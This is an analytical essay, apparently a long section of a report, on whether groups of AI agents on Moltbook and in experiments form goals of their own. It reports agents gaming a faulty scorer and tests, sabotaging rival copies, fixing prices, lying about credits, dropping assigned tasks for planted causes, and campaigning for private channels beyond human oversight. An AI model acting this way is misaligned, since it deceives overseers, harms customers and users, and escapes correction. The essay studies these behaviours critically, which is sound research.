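The argument has two parts. The first uses the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, which implies that the agents' information about π* can't increase from one round to the next if no new information about it comes in. The second concerns rare safe behaviour. If the agents give a certain kind of careful answer once in 1,000 texts, and each round contains 1,000 texts, the chance that no such answer appears in a round is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Wang and colleagues assume that when these answers and everything similar are missing from the data, retraining tends to make them even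 rarer, and so more likely to be missing from the next round. Probability then moves either to unsafe texts or to a narrower range of safe ones, and the divergence grows in both cases.

This doesn't show that safety is "always vanishing", as in the paper's subtitle, because information that can't increase might still stay constant. The second part applies only once some safe behaviour has become very rare, and it depends on the assumption about retraining. The formal corollary is more modest, with isolated self-evolution only "typically" leading to degradation. The measure also counts some harmless changes as losses. For example, agents that answered every message with the same polite sentence would be far from the standard but would do little harm. Rare unsafe answers should also drop out of the data if rare safe ones do.

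Moltbook doesn't meet the assumptions, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a closed system. Reading posts there doesn't retrain the agents' models. The site is also far from isolated. Operators give their agents tasks, edit their files and switch them off. Agents bring in material from the web and from their users' work, people have posted under agents' names, and developers replace old models with new ones trained elsewhere. Some of this outside influence is bad, and an operator who hasn't looked at an agent for months corrects very little.

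The argument fits better where a developer has models write problems, solve them and train on the results without outside checks. Wang and colleagues ran two small systems of self-improving agents for 20 rounds, and both became less truthful and easier to trick into harmful answers. The argument no longer applies if the developer lets in some outside information, and the researchers propose human reviewers, fresh data and regular comparisons with the original model. Even in a closed system, though, losing a restraint is different from gaining a goal, because an agent that no longer refuses harmful requests still needs someone to make them.

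### Spreading an aim and creating one

Wu and colleagues compare the first appearance of an unsafe strategy to a mutation and its spread to contagion. A mutation may be very unlikely in any one decision, but a large community makes many decisions. If the chance is one in 100,000 per decision, and 1,000 agents each make 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one mutation is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. The risk would be the same if the agents worked separately, but on a forum other agents can read about the strategy and copy it.

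Reading alone mostly spreads aims that already exist, though careless copying can alter them. No one told the agents in Papadopoulos and colleagues' study to value Linux computers; that idea emerged from repeated rewording. Votes select among the changes agents write, and favouring one small change after another can produce an aim that no agent or person ever proposed.

Memory can also turn role-play into a goal. Suppose an agent, playing along with a dramatic thread, writes "I am the guardian of the silent agents" in its SOUL.md file. The agent may have no lasting aim when it writes this, but at the next session it reads the line as an instruction and begins to act on it. This can happen even if neither the operator nor the thread's author wanted a guardian.

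Copies of one model can develop a common aim without any one agent adopting it first, because a leaning too weak to notice in one agent may become strong in a group. Training can also create a disposition that no post stated, as the experiment with self-descriptions suggests. In both cases the aim develops from what people or earlier training supplied, so it would be new only in the sense that nobody chose it.

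The five routes can give a group a goal that its members lack only if the group also has a way to make joint decisions, such as a vote or a shared list of tasks that agents take up and pass on.

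## What have experiments with groups of agents found?

In experiments, agents readily pick up habits from one another, and some abandon their assigned task for a cause that a researcher planted. There is much less evidence that a group can form a lasting aim by itself. This section distinguishes four outcomes that are easy to confuse. Agents have a shared habit if they come to act alike, for example by using the same name for something. An agent has lost its goal if it no longer pursues its task, whatever it does instead. A trait has transferred if one model's disposition appears in another. A new goal is one that was neither assigned nor planted by an experimenter.

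### Cheating that spreads

In 2026, Google DeepMind asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical statements and forbade them to cheat. The agents could post on a bulletin board, message one another privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library. According to Clark, the group had correctly proved 37 of the statements after 57 minutes. Then one agent found a flaw in the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed its task. Within another 27 minutes, the group had used the flaw to get the other 34 marked as solved.

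Only 14 of the agents cheated, five of them after hesitating. Some of them saw fake proofs enter the library and concluded that the warning against cheating was a bluff. Others kept losing problems to cheaters while still working on honest proofs. Most agents, 62 in all, never noticed the cheating because the problems ran out so fast.

The remaining 24 agents refused to cheat and objected. One wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving until the organisers restored integrity, a sacrifice of the kind that usually counts as evidence of a goal. But the operator had asked for genuine proofs, so this goal was assigned. The objectors achieved little because nobody was reading their reports and they couldn't remove fake proofs. The agents that cheated were still trying to get credit for solved problems. They had dropped part of their assignment and picked up a shared habit, but they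 had not gained a new goal.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments testing whether agents cheat because they see others do it, which a case study like this can't establish. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Among agents running gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

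Part of this effect has little to do with other agents. Agents that saw no one else's work cheated in 30 of 68 cases when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and in 4 of 68 when not told this. An agent that sees a teammate's cheat accepted learns the same thing about the scorer and also gets a working example. The example matters too, because 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat they saw.

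The cheating was a shared habit that depended heavily on what was in the agents' context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Vaid also planted a single cheat in each of several networks of 256 agents. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

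Some models copied cheats more readily than others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. About four-fifths of the agents in Vaid's experiments ran on the same model, and Vaid introduced the first cheat in most of the experiments.

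### Rivals, truces and price-fixing

Agents can also come into conflict, even if they run on the same model. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew about the others at first. Over four hours, the agents typically decided that someone was obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Nobody had asked for sabotage, but it served each agent's assignment, which makes it an example of a harmful instrumental subgoal.

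The researchers ran 120 such episodes with each model. Most episodes with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. In several episodes, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers then gave up their own users' instructions and handed the program to the winner.

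This comes close to a group goal. The agents invented a way to decide jointly, and the group ended up aiming to use the fastest language, which none of its members had started out wanting to do. The losing agents individually lost their assigned goals. Yet one agent's reasoning shows that it looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, its assigned language. The assigned goals still influenced how agents used the new procedure, and all three users would plausibly have wanted their agents to stop a pointless fight.

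In another experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. Each agent was doing what its operator asked, so someone checking for unassigned goals would find nothing wrong, even though customers would pay more.

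Some of the agents' choices matched even though the agents hadn't influenced each other. When 30 copies of a model started on a game project at the same moment, 18 of them named their version of the code "mvp-game-loop".

### Fifteen days in a simulated town

Most experiments end within hours, but in *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran simulated towns of ten agents for 15 days each. The agents had persistent memory, live news and more than 120 tools, and each had a loose role such as "conflict mediator" or "community anchor". They could pass laws by a 70% vote. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the tools made all three possible. An agent died if it ran out of energy or the others voted to remove it.

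Four towns each used a single model, and a fifth mixed all four. The table shows the share of actions that broke those rules.

| Model | Alive after 15 days in its own town | Violations in its own town | Violations in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

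Three agents survived in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the agents around it, an effect they call normative drift. The evidence that other models can improve an agent's behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they can worsen it. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in the all-Grok town, while the increase among Claude agents was three violations in 8,168 actions, by two agents. Even the Grok comparison is rough, since all the agents in the all-Grok town died within four days and each town was run only once.

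The Claude town had no recorded violence, but it had the most confirmed lies, with 18 cases in which an agent begging for credits claimed to have none while the town's ledger showed that it had some. Agents needed credits to keep running, so these lies were probably a means to an end.

The mixed town also produced some of the best candidates for new goals seen in experiments. Its two Claude agents began a series of research papers that cited one another, and one of the two built a monument to agents that had died. Later, the survivors voted to create a new member and spent several days preparing to welcome it, with a protocol and a published letter, but it never arrived.

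Nobody had told the agents to take on these projects, which went on for days. But the designers had given them tools for blogging, building and adding members, and no assigned work that the projects would interrupt, so the agents would have filled their time with something. To find out how firmly the agents held these aims, someone would have to block the projects, or offer the agents paid work and see what they dropped.

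### Causes that researchers planted

An agent can take up a cause and neglect its assigned work. Papadopoulos and colleagues put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one of them to promote a cause by private message. In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the cause was whale welfare, the other agents began writing software to translate whale calls, planned to contact researchers, and recorded the project in their memory files. They had lost their assigned goal and adopted one they hadn't been given. The group hadn't created this new goal, though, because it came from the instructed agent's prompt.

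Harmful causes spread less well. Agents running Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 adopted a doctrine of AI supremacy, but those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Even among the Gemini agents that adopted it, seriously harmful acts were rare, although agents often discussed converting or "purging" the others. The researchers had selected the messages for persuasiveness over many generations, so the results show what agents can adopt under pressure but are weak evidence of how often such causes arise unaided.

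The researchers also ran separate experiments with chains of agents. Agents that had coding tasks were less likely to spread an idea, mostly because they focused on the work and didn't mention the idea.

### How a group comes to prefer a name

A group can acquire a preference that nobody gave it, and an older experiment shows how, step by step. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list without conferring. Each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five meetings. Their instructions didn't mention a wider group, and they earned nothing for agreement across the group.

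The groups settled on a single name even with ten letters to choose from, and groups running three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds. Some letters won much more often than others. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M, and studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct chose between them.

An agent has no memory to use at its first meeting. In 10,000 trials of that first choice, the model chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss.

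By the second meeting, an agent has one of four histories, all about equally likely. If both agents chose M last time, it picks M again with probability 0.990. If both chose Q, it picks M with probability 0.003. If it chose Q and its partner chose M, it nearly always switches, picking M with probability 0.951. If it chose M and its partner chose Q, it picks M with probability 0.005. These probabilities average 0.487, so there is still no clear preference overall.

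The preference appears at the third meeting. The table shows the eight most likely histories, with each agent's choice first and its partner's second.

| First meeting | Second meeting | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 0.549 |
| M, Q | Q, M | 0.848 |
| Q, M | M, M | 1.000 |
| M, Q | Q, Q | 0.004 |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 0.936 |
| M, M | M, Q | 0.159 |
| M, M | M, M | 0.999 |
| Q, Q | Q, Q | 0.011 |

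The rows come in pairs that are identical except that Q and M are swapped. If the model treated the letters alike, the two chances of choosing M in each pair would add up to 1. Three of the pairs come fairly close, but the first, which covers agents that have failed to match twice, adds up to about 1.4. These agents switch to M 85% of the time if their last partner chose M, but switch to Q only 45% of the time if their last partner chose Q. The average of all eight rows is 0.563, and this pair accounts for nearly four-fifths of the excess over 0.5.

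The preference then reinforces itself. If 56.3% of choices are M, two random partners will both choose M about 32% of the time (0.563 × 0.563) and both choose Q about 19% of the time. Agents stick with a name that has just matched their partner's, so more of them settle on M and others encounter it more often, until the whole group uses it.

Testing a fresh agent would miss this preference, but testing a single agent with each possible memory would reveal it, which is how the researchers found its source. The agents' use of M is also a shared habit and not yet a goal. The experimenters gave them the goal of matching their partners, and M was the name they ended up using to do it. M would look like a goal only if the agents stuck with it when doing so lost them points.

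Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups held to a name by planting agents that always used the other one. The share of planted agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. In a similar experiment with people, it was about 25%. Groups running Llama-3.1 gave up the less favoured name without any planted agents.

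Later work shows that group size affects the outcome. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues recorded a model's response to every possible memory and used the records to simulate much larger groups. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there was none. For example, single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but in groups of six or more the preference reversed. As groups grew, the outcome became more predictable, until the same word won every time. This took only two agents for some words and about 10,000 for others, so a trial with a few dozen agents may not show what a large community will do.

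With opinions, agents have no points to gain by agreeing, but they still tend to follow the majority. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reduces this to a formula for the chance that an agent supports the first of two opinions:

P = ½ [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 (everyone supports the second opinion) to 1 (everyone supports the first). The model's own leaning is h, and β is how strongly it tends to follow others. The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1, a slight leaning toward the first opinion. When the group is evenly split, an agent supports the first opinion about 60% of the time. When nine-tenths of the group supports the second, m is −0.8 and the chance falls to about 6%, so the group can stay with the second opinion even though its members lean toward the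 first.

Whether planted agents can permanently shift such a group depends on the question. On gender and sex, 35 planted agents were enough in a group of 50, even though the agents had no memory of earlier rounds. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, where the model had a stronger leaning, even 225 planted agents shifted the group only temporarily. The agents came to share a habit of opinion, but the researchers didn't test whether they would act on it.

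### Drift, hidden traits and spiritual talk

In 2025, Arike and colleagues studied single agents, rather than communities, over long runs. They gave each agent a goal in its instructions and then exposed it to pressure from competing objectives. The best performer, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. Drift was associated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the context as it got longer. An agent can therefore lose its goal without other agents being involved. In Anthropic's later language contest, agents gave up their goals through negotiation.

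Cloud and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another. They made a model fond of owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy came to prefer owls too. The preference generally did not transfer when the two models had different origins. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a later study by Weckbecker and colleagues that tried something similar without retraining. In that study, harmless-looking conversations seeded with carefully chosen words shifted other agents' favourite animals. A trait of this sort could become a goal if it concerned something an agent can act on, but liking owls is very different from trying to promote them.

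The last result comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, which describes pairs of copies left to talk to each other with no particular task. In 90% to 100% of conversations, they soon turned to consciousness and their own existence. Most went on to gratitude, cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, but the copies didn't act on these ideas. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to fall into. It is a shared habit that nobody had trained for on purpose. When the copies had a specific task or role, they still drifted into this state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases, so in those cases they also lost the goal they had been given.

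This sort of language may nevertheless help other ideas to spread. When Papadopoulos and colleagues rewrote their self-spreading messages without the talk of resonance and consciousness, the harmful ones spread less well on average. They also found an internal pattern in two models that was associated with these themes. When they strengthened it, the models contacted other agents more often, though the pattern may partly have reflected the original messages' instructions to spread.

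### What the laboratory leaves out

In most of these experiments an agent can lose only points or invented credits, and it may suspect this. One of the objectors in the DeepMind experiment speculated that the exercise was a test of its alignment. An agent that thinks so may behave better than it would in real work. But an agent with nothing real at stake may also be more willing to play along with a dramatic idea.

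Nearly all the groups consisted of copies of a single model. The results probably overstate how easily habits take hold in a mixed community, and they provide little evidence of how models from different companies influence each other. Akkil and colleagues' town did mix models, but it had only two or three agents of each kind.

Human owners, who can correct an agent or cause trouble themselves, are mostly missing too. *Agents of Chaos (2026)* describes a more realistic trial, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had persistent memory and their own email and chat accounts. Some agents obeyed non-owners who had no authority over them, so a human outsider can redirect an agent just as another agent can. The study was exploratory and the researchers were sometimes deliberately hostile, so it doesn't show how common this would be.

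The most important limitation of these experiments may be that they were short. Vaid's networks ran for five rounds per problem, Anthropic's disputes for four hours and the simulated towns for 15 days. These runs were too short to test Redwood Research's concern about aims that build up through months of saved notes. By contrast, agents had been posting on Moltbook for more than eight months by October 2026.

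## Did the agents on Moltbook form goals of their own?

Nobody has shown that an agent on Moltbook acquired a lasting goal of its own. Most of the posts that alarmed people in the site's first days led to nothing, and humans probably prompted several of the famous ones. But language models wrote much of the text, and in at least one case an agent seems to have retained an idea from another agent.

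### The posts that caused alarm

On Moltbook's second day, an agent called Memeothy founded a religion, Crustafarianism, and invited other agents to become its prophets. Fortune (2026) reported that the religion soon had five tenets and a scripture, the Book of Molt. In a post reproduced by ForkLog, the agent's owner, known as rk, said the agent had written the theology and built a website "while i slept", and that there were 43 prophets by morning. Scott Alexander doubted this account in Astral Codex Ten. He guessed that Crustafarianism outlasted other religions because rk had guided the agent or given it a standing instruction to keep working on the project.

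The religion did lead to some action. It had a website, and an agent that wanted to be a prophet reportedly had to run a script that rewrote its SOUL.md file, which could carry the religion into every later session. But nobody seems to have checked whether converts worked any differently for their owners.

The most frightening post was probably "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", which called humans a plague. Futurism reported that Bryan Johnson, a technology investor, shared a screenshot and called it "terrifying". The account was called Evil, according to the Express Tribune. The name sounds like a character that somebody had set up, but it isn't clear who ran the account. Tech Brew (2026), like Ethan Mollick, pointed to the science fiction in models' training data. Rebellious talk can also be used to manipulate agents, and *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists appeals to "liberation" among the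 tactics for getting them to ignore their safety training. There is no sign that Evil, or any agent that read the manifesto, took a step towards a purge.

The calls for private channels have a clearer origin. Futurism described posts about an "agent-only language" that would let agents talk without human oversight, and an influential agent called Eudaemon_0 campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents. Alexander found that Eudaemon's user had built the messaging app it was recommending. He attributed the campaign to too much loyalty to a human, perhaps with some direct control by the user, rather than to rebellion.

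Yet this campaign also produced the best example on Moltbook of an idea moving from one agent to another. An agent called AI-Noon, whose owner used it for reminders of Islamic prayer times, had been writing about *ikhlas* (sincerity) and *riya* (doing good for show). Eudaemon began to mention the distinction everywhere, apparently after a private conversation with AI-Noon. Alexander suspected that the app kept other agents' messages permanently in Eudaemon's context. If so, a person had built the mechanism that spread the idea, but it could have spread without either agent's owner intending it.

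### People behind the posts

An owner can shape what an agent posts without writing the posts. Alexander searched X for the prompts that owners used and found four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most of the prompts were some version of "go viral" or "be crazy". An agent that responds to such a prompt by posting a manifesto is doing what its owner asked. Four is a tiny sample, though, and owners who gave more specific orders had less reason to mention them.

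Many owners also had something to sell. An agent called Shellraiser declared itself king and received 316,416 upvotes, more than the number of agents on the site, while a cryptocurrency token in its honour went on sale. Token schemes later dominated the site. Feng and colleagues found that 57.2% of the million posts in their dataset were machine-readable messages for creating or trading one family of tokens. These messages made up 96% of posts on 9 February. *When Agents Talk* (2026) sorts malicious activity on Moltbook into 74 classes and profiles two dedicated spam campaigns. Outsiders could also have written some posts while agents' log-in credentials were exposed.

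Will Douglas Heaven argued in *Moltbook was peak AI theater* (MIT Technology Review, 6 February) that even the posts written by bots were "more puppetry than autonomy", a claim quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026). Cobus Greyling of Kore.ai, a company that builds agents for businesses, told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". *Welcome to Moltbook*, on the discussion site LessWrong, likewise described the posts as imitative and performative.

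Greyling is right that people set the agents up, but the claim is too strong for individual posts. On a scheduled visit, the model writes the text even if the owner is asleep. In *Best Of Moltbook*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that he had asked his own copy of Claude to take part and that its comments were much like everyone else's. One comment, about the gap between an agent's sessions, drew on the files Claude was debugging for him at the time. Alexander also pointed out that comments were arriving too fast for people to have written them all.

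This is good evidence that the typical Moltbook comment needed no human author, but weaker evidence about the famous posts. Alexander tested one agent, which he had asked to join in, and it wrote comments but didn't found a religion. He warned that any particularly interesting post might still have started with a human.

Even genuine posts may be untrue. One agent said that it used to spend weeks debating software designs, which no agent could have done at the time. But an agent's unlikely story about a job from the previous year matched a Reddit post that its owner had written eight months earlier. The researcher who compiled the *Moltbook Data Repository* warned that models had invented many of the stories, perhaps a large majority. Posts in which agents describe defying their owners therefore can't all be counted as real defiance.

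### Can timing reveal a human hand?

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell self-running accounts from human-steered ones by when they posted. An agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who steps in to prompt it should make them uneven. Li measured unevenness by the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

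Suppose two agents each post five times in 16 hours. One leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and the other leaves gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours. Both average four hours between posts, but the coefficient of variation is about 0.18 for the first and 1.44 for the second. Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered Moltbook's first two weeks. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classified as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced; the rest fell in between. Another 46,094 agents, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

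Li then looked for who first wrote about each of six themes that had attracted attention. The last column of the table is based on a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which Moltbook made every agent log in again. Li reasoned that themes dependent on human effort would fade when owners had to set things up again.

| Theme | Timing of its first author | Fall in share of content after the shutdown |
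|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Token promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed (CoV 0.88) | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret language | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

Li attributed the first four of the six themes to people. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's instructions to agents, and the evidence on secret languages was inconclusive. None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account.

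Li may well be right about the famous posts, but the timing is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because agents can post unevenly without human involvement. An agent that visits every four hours, with a one-in-four chance of posting each time, would have a CoV of about 0.87, almost the same as that of the first author hostile to humans.

The schedule itself also changed during the study. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to show that the site shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every visit, for eight days on the old schedule and five on the new one, would have followed its instructions perfectly, but its CoV would be about 1.2 and Li's method would label it human-influenced.

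Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 busiest agents that were still active in March. Ninety-nine of them had irregular timing but were obviously automated, with typical gaps of less than four minutes. These figures include comments, which Li left out, so the two analyses aren't directly comparable. Automation doesn't rule out human control, since a person can write a script that posts advertisements in bursts. A regular schedule also doesn't mean that the agent chose its subject, because an owner can order an agent to promote a token every four hours. Li found no significant association between an account's timing and signs of promotion in its posts.

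The evidence from the shutdown is hard to interpret. Li reports in one passage that human-steered agents returned first, and in another that scheduled agents resumed before people came back. If people came back first, it is odd that the themes they were supposedly sustaining shrank. The novelty may have worn off. The population was also changing, with 37,130 agents posting for the first time after the early period.

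Researchers disagree on how many people were involved. Wiz counted about 17,000 owners. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 owner accounts on X, nearly all linked to one agent each, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Li found that four accounts wrote about a third of the comments in the initial sample, often within seconds of one another, and inferred that they had a single controller. Both findings could be true, because many registered agents never posted and one person can open several X accounts. About 71% of the owner accounts had neither a picture nor a description, as one would expect of accounts opened only to register agents.

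*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public traces alone can't show how much the agents' own decisions drove their actions. That seems right about authorship in general. But even proof that a person wrote the first Crustafarian post wouldn't settle what the agents that read it did next.

### Did contact change the agents?

Li, Li and Zhou (2026) ran the most direct test of whether agents on Moltbook influenced one another in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects had similar numbers. To measure the effect of votes, they picked out the top and bottom 30% by score from a run of an agent's posts, typically ten. They then checked whether the agent's next posts moved towards the popular ones and away from the unpopular ones. When they repeated the calculation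 with the scores shuffled at random, the results were almost identical, so votes had no detectable effect on what agents wrote about next.

Commenting on another agent's post did not, on average, bring an agent's later posts closer to it in meaning either. The researchers compared about 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting with about 20 it wrote afterwards. Agents did change subject over time, but in no common direction, and the most active agents changed least. The most influential agents differed from day to day, so no fixed group of leaders emerged.

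These results seem to contradict Feng and colleagues' finding that most agents strayed from their self-descriptions after their most upvoted post, but their comparison couldn't separate the effect of votes from ordinary drift. Feng and colleagues also report that rewards encouraged posting. The agents with the highest scores wrote about 60% of their posts after their most upvoted one, compared with about 35% for agents with low positive scores. But an agent may instead accumulate a high score because it keeps posting.

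An average of zero does not rule out exceptions. Eudaemon was one agent among tens of thousands, so its new interest in *ikhlas* would hardly affect the figures. The method also compares topics rather than purposes, so an agent that went from mocking a cause to campaigning for it might appear not to have changed.

### Complaints, warnings and instructions

Agents reacted, at least in words, to behaviour they disapproved of. When the token messages flooded Moltbook, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing them in communities unrelated to tokens. About a third of these were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some came from communities the messages had never reached. The researchers concluded that agents enforce shared norms much as people do.

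But if the agents wanted to get rid of the spam, they made little use of the tools they had. They could downvote posts, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.1% of posts received no downvotes. In the first week, Alexander saw agents suggest countermeasures against spammers and then drop the matter. Daily posts about cryptocurrency in Moltbook's main community fell from 24,055 to 4,167 after Moltbook told agents on 14 February not to promote it there.

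Agents also warned one another about risky instructions. Manik and Wang studied 39,026 posts, of which about 18% contained language urging readers to do something, according to the summary by Zerhoudi and colleagues. These posts were more likely than others to draw replies cautioning against unsafe behaviour, and hostile replies were rare. This is mildly reassuring, since a warning from one agent may stop another from following a bad instruction. But developers train models to give such warnings, so the replies may not reflect a norm the community developed. We also can't tell from the replies whether any reader carried out the instructions.

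Moltbook's own rules and instructions had much clearer effects than anything the agents wrote. When the site limited what newcomers could do in their first 24 hours, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 33 to 4. That drop is weak evidence about the agents themselves, because a site can enforce a limit whatever its users want. A redesign of the checklist that agents fetch at each visit cut posting by about half, while general advice such as "upvote good posts" had little effect until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist. This difference between advice and checklist is more informative, because it shows that agents followed the checklist, as their owners had told them to.

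### Human-like statistics without a common purpose

Over eight months and more than four million posts, Moltbook as a whole looked rather like a human forum. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted huge discussions while most attracted few comments or none. Interest in a post also faded much as it does on human forums: a ten-hour-old post received new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. To get usable figures, they first had to remove 33,578 posts flooded by spam bots, which made up under 1% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

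One robust difference from people is that upvotes on Moltbook grow more slowly than comments. On Reddit, a discussion with ten times as many comments has roughly ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including contentious subjects and the author's popularity, and consider the cause an open question. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that comments and votes are generally mismatched because agents were told in their checklist to comment, but for a long time weren't told to vote.

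Despite these totals, there was little conversation. In the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied, 91.4% of authors whose posts drew comments never commented in the discussion, and in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. Longer discussions had a little more structure. De Marzo and colleagues found that in those with at least 25 comments, the longest chain was typically three comments deep. A program that classifies arguments detected no argumentative link between 65% of comments and what they were replying to, and almost no disagreement. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes the same lack of interaction in the agents' network, where groups formed around a few hub agents whose commenters didn't interact with one another.

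Agents can produce human-like totals while holding empty conversations, because the statistics don't depend on what the participants want. If a feed shows popular posts to more agents, and agents reply to whatever it shows them, a few posts will get a huge number of replies. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduces much of the group behaviour of agents on a public wiki with models in which each agent only copies what it sees.

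Conformity on Moltbook was equally shallow. Feng and colleagues identified a recurring style of post in 130 of the 189 larger communities they examined, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most communities covered nearly every subject. The travel community had no posts about travel, and the chess community discussed almost everything except chess. The agents had picked up shared formatting habits without adopting their communities' supposed purposes.

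### Persistence, new means, cost and setting

The evidence from Moltbook bears far better on the tests of persistence and new means than on those of cost and changed setting.

Most agents didn't stay long enough to show a lasting aim. In the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, 92.7% of the agents that had acted at least five times were inactive for the last two days. Some may have stopped because their owners removed Moltbook from their task lists. After a few days on the site, Alexander called it a graveyard of abandoned projects and blamed the limited ability of the models at the time. The best could complete about half of the programming tasks that take a person four hours, which is long enough to write a religious manifesto but not to build up a church. Alexander expected this limit to be temporary, because the length of task that models could handle was doubling about every five months.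 The failures of February 2026 are therefore weak evidence about later agents.

The exceptions were Crustafarianism, a rival faith called Emergence, and Eudaemon's campaign for communication between agents, which all continued for days. But a recurring theme in an agent's posts could come from its owner's prompt, a file the agent had written, or an app that kept sending it the same messages. The aim would clearly be assigned only if it came from the owner's prompt, and the posts look the same whatever the source.

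Token promotion came closest to surviving an obstacle. Its share of posts in Moltbook's main community had fallen to 15% by late February. On 25 February the site introduced a new check on posts and relaxed some other rules, and in the following week the share rose to 53%. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that promoters had got past the check or taken advantage of the looser rules. The behaviour was persistent, but it served the agents' owners, who stood to make money from the tokens. The owners could also have changed their agents' instructions when the old ones stopped working. The hostile and religious themes did not recover in this way in Li's data.

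The public record is weakest on whether agents gave anything up to pursue a goal. No dataset links what agents wrote on Moltbook to how they did their other work. A strike proposed by an agent called ClaudeAlliance could have provided a test. On 1 March, agents would switch to open-source models for 24 hours to put pressure on the companies that sell access to their usual models. Two other agents offered to join. Alexander said that even a small strike would have made him take Moltbook more seriously. Posting fell by about half around that date, which Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to the redesigned checklist. In any case, the proposed strike would have shown up in the model companies' records, not on Moltbook.

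The agents' activity had some small real effects. One agent offered others a dollar in cryptocurrency to review a product and post about it, and at least one seems to have done the work and received the money. But the product belonged to the first agent's owner, so the offer served an assigned goal.

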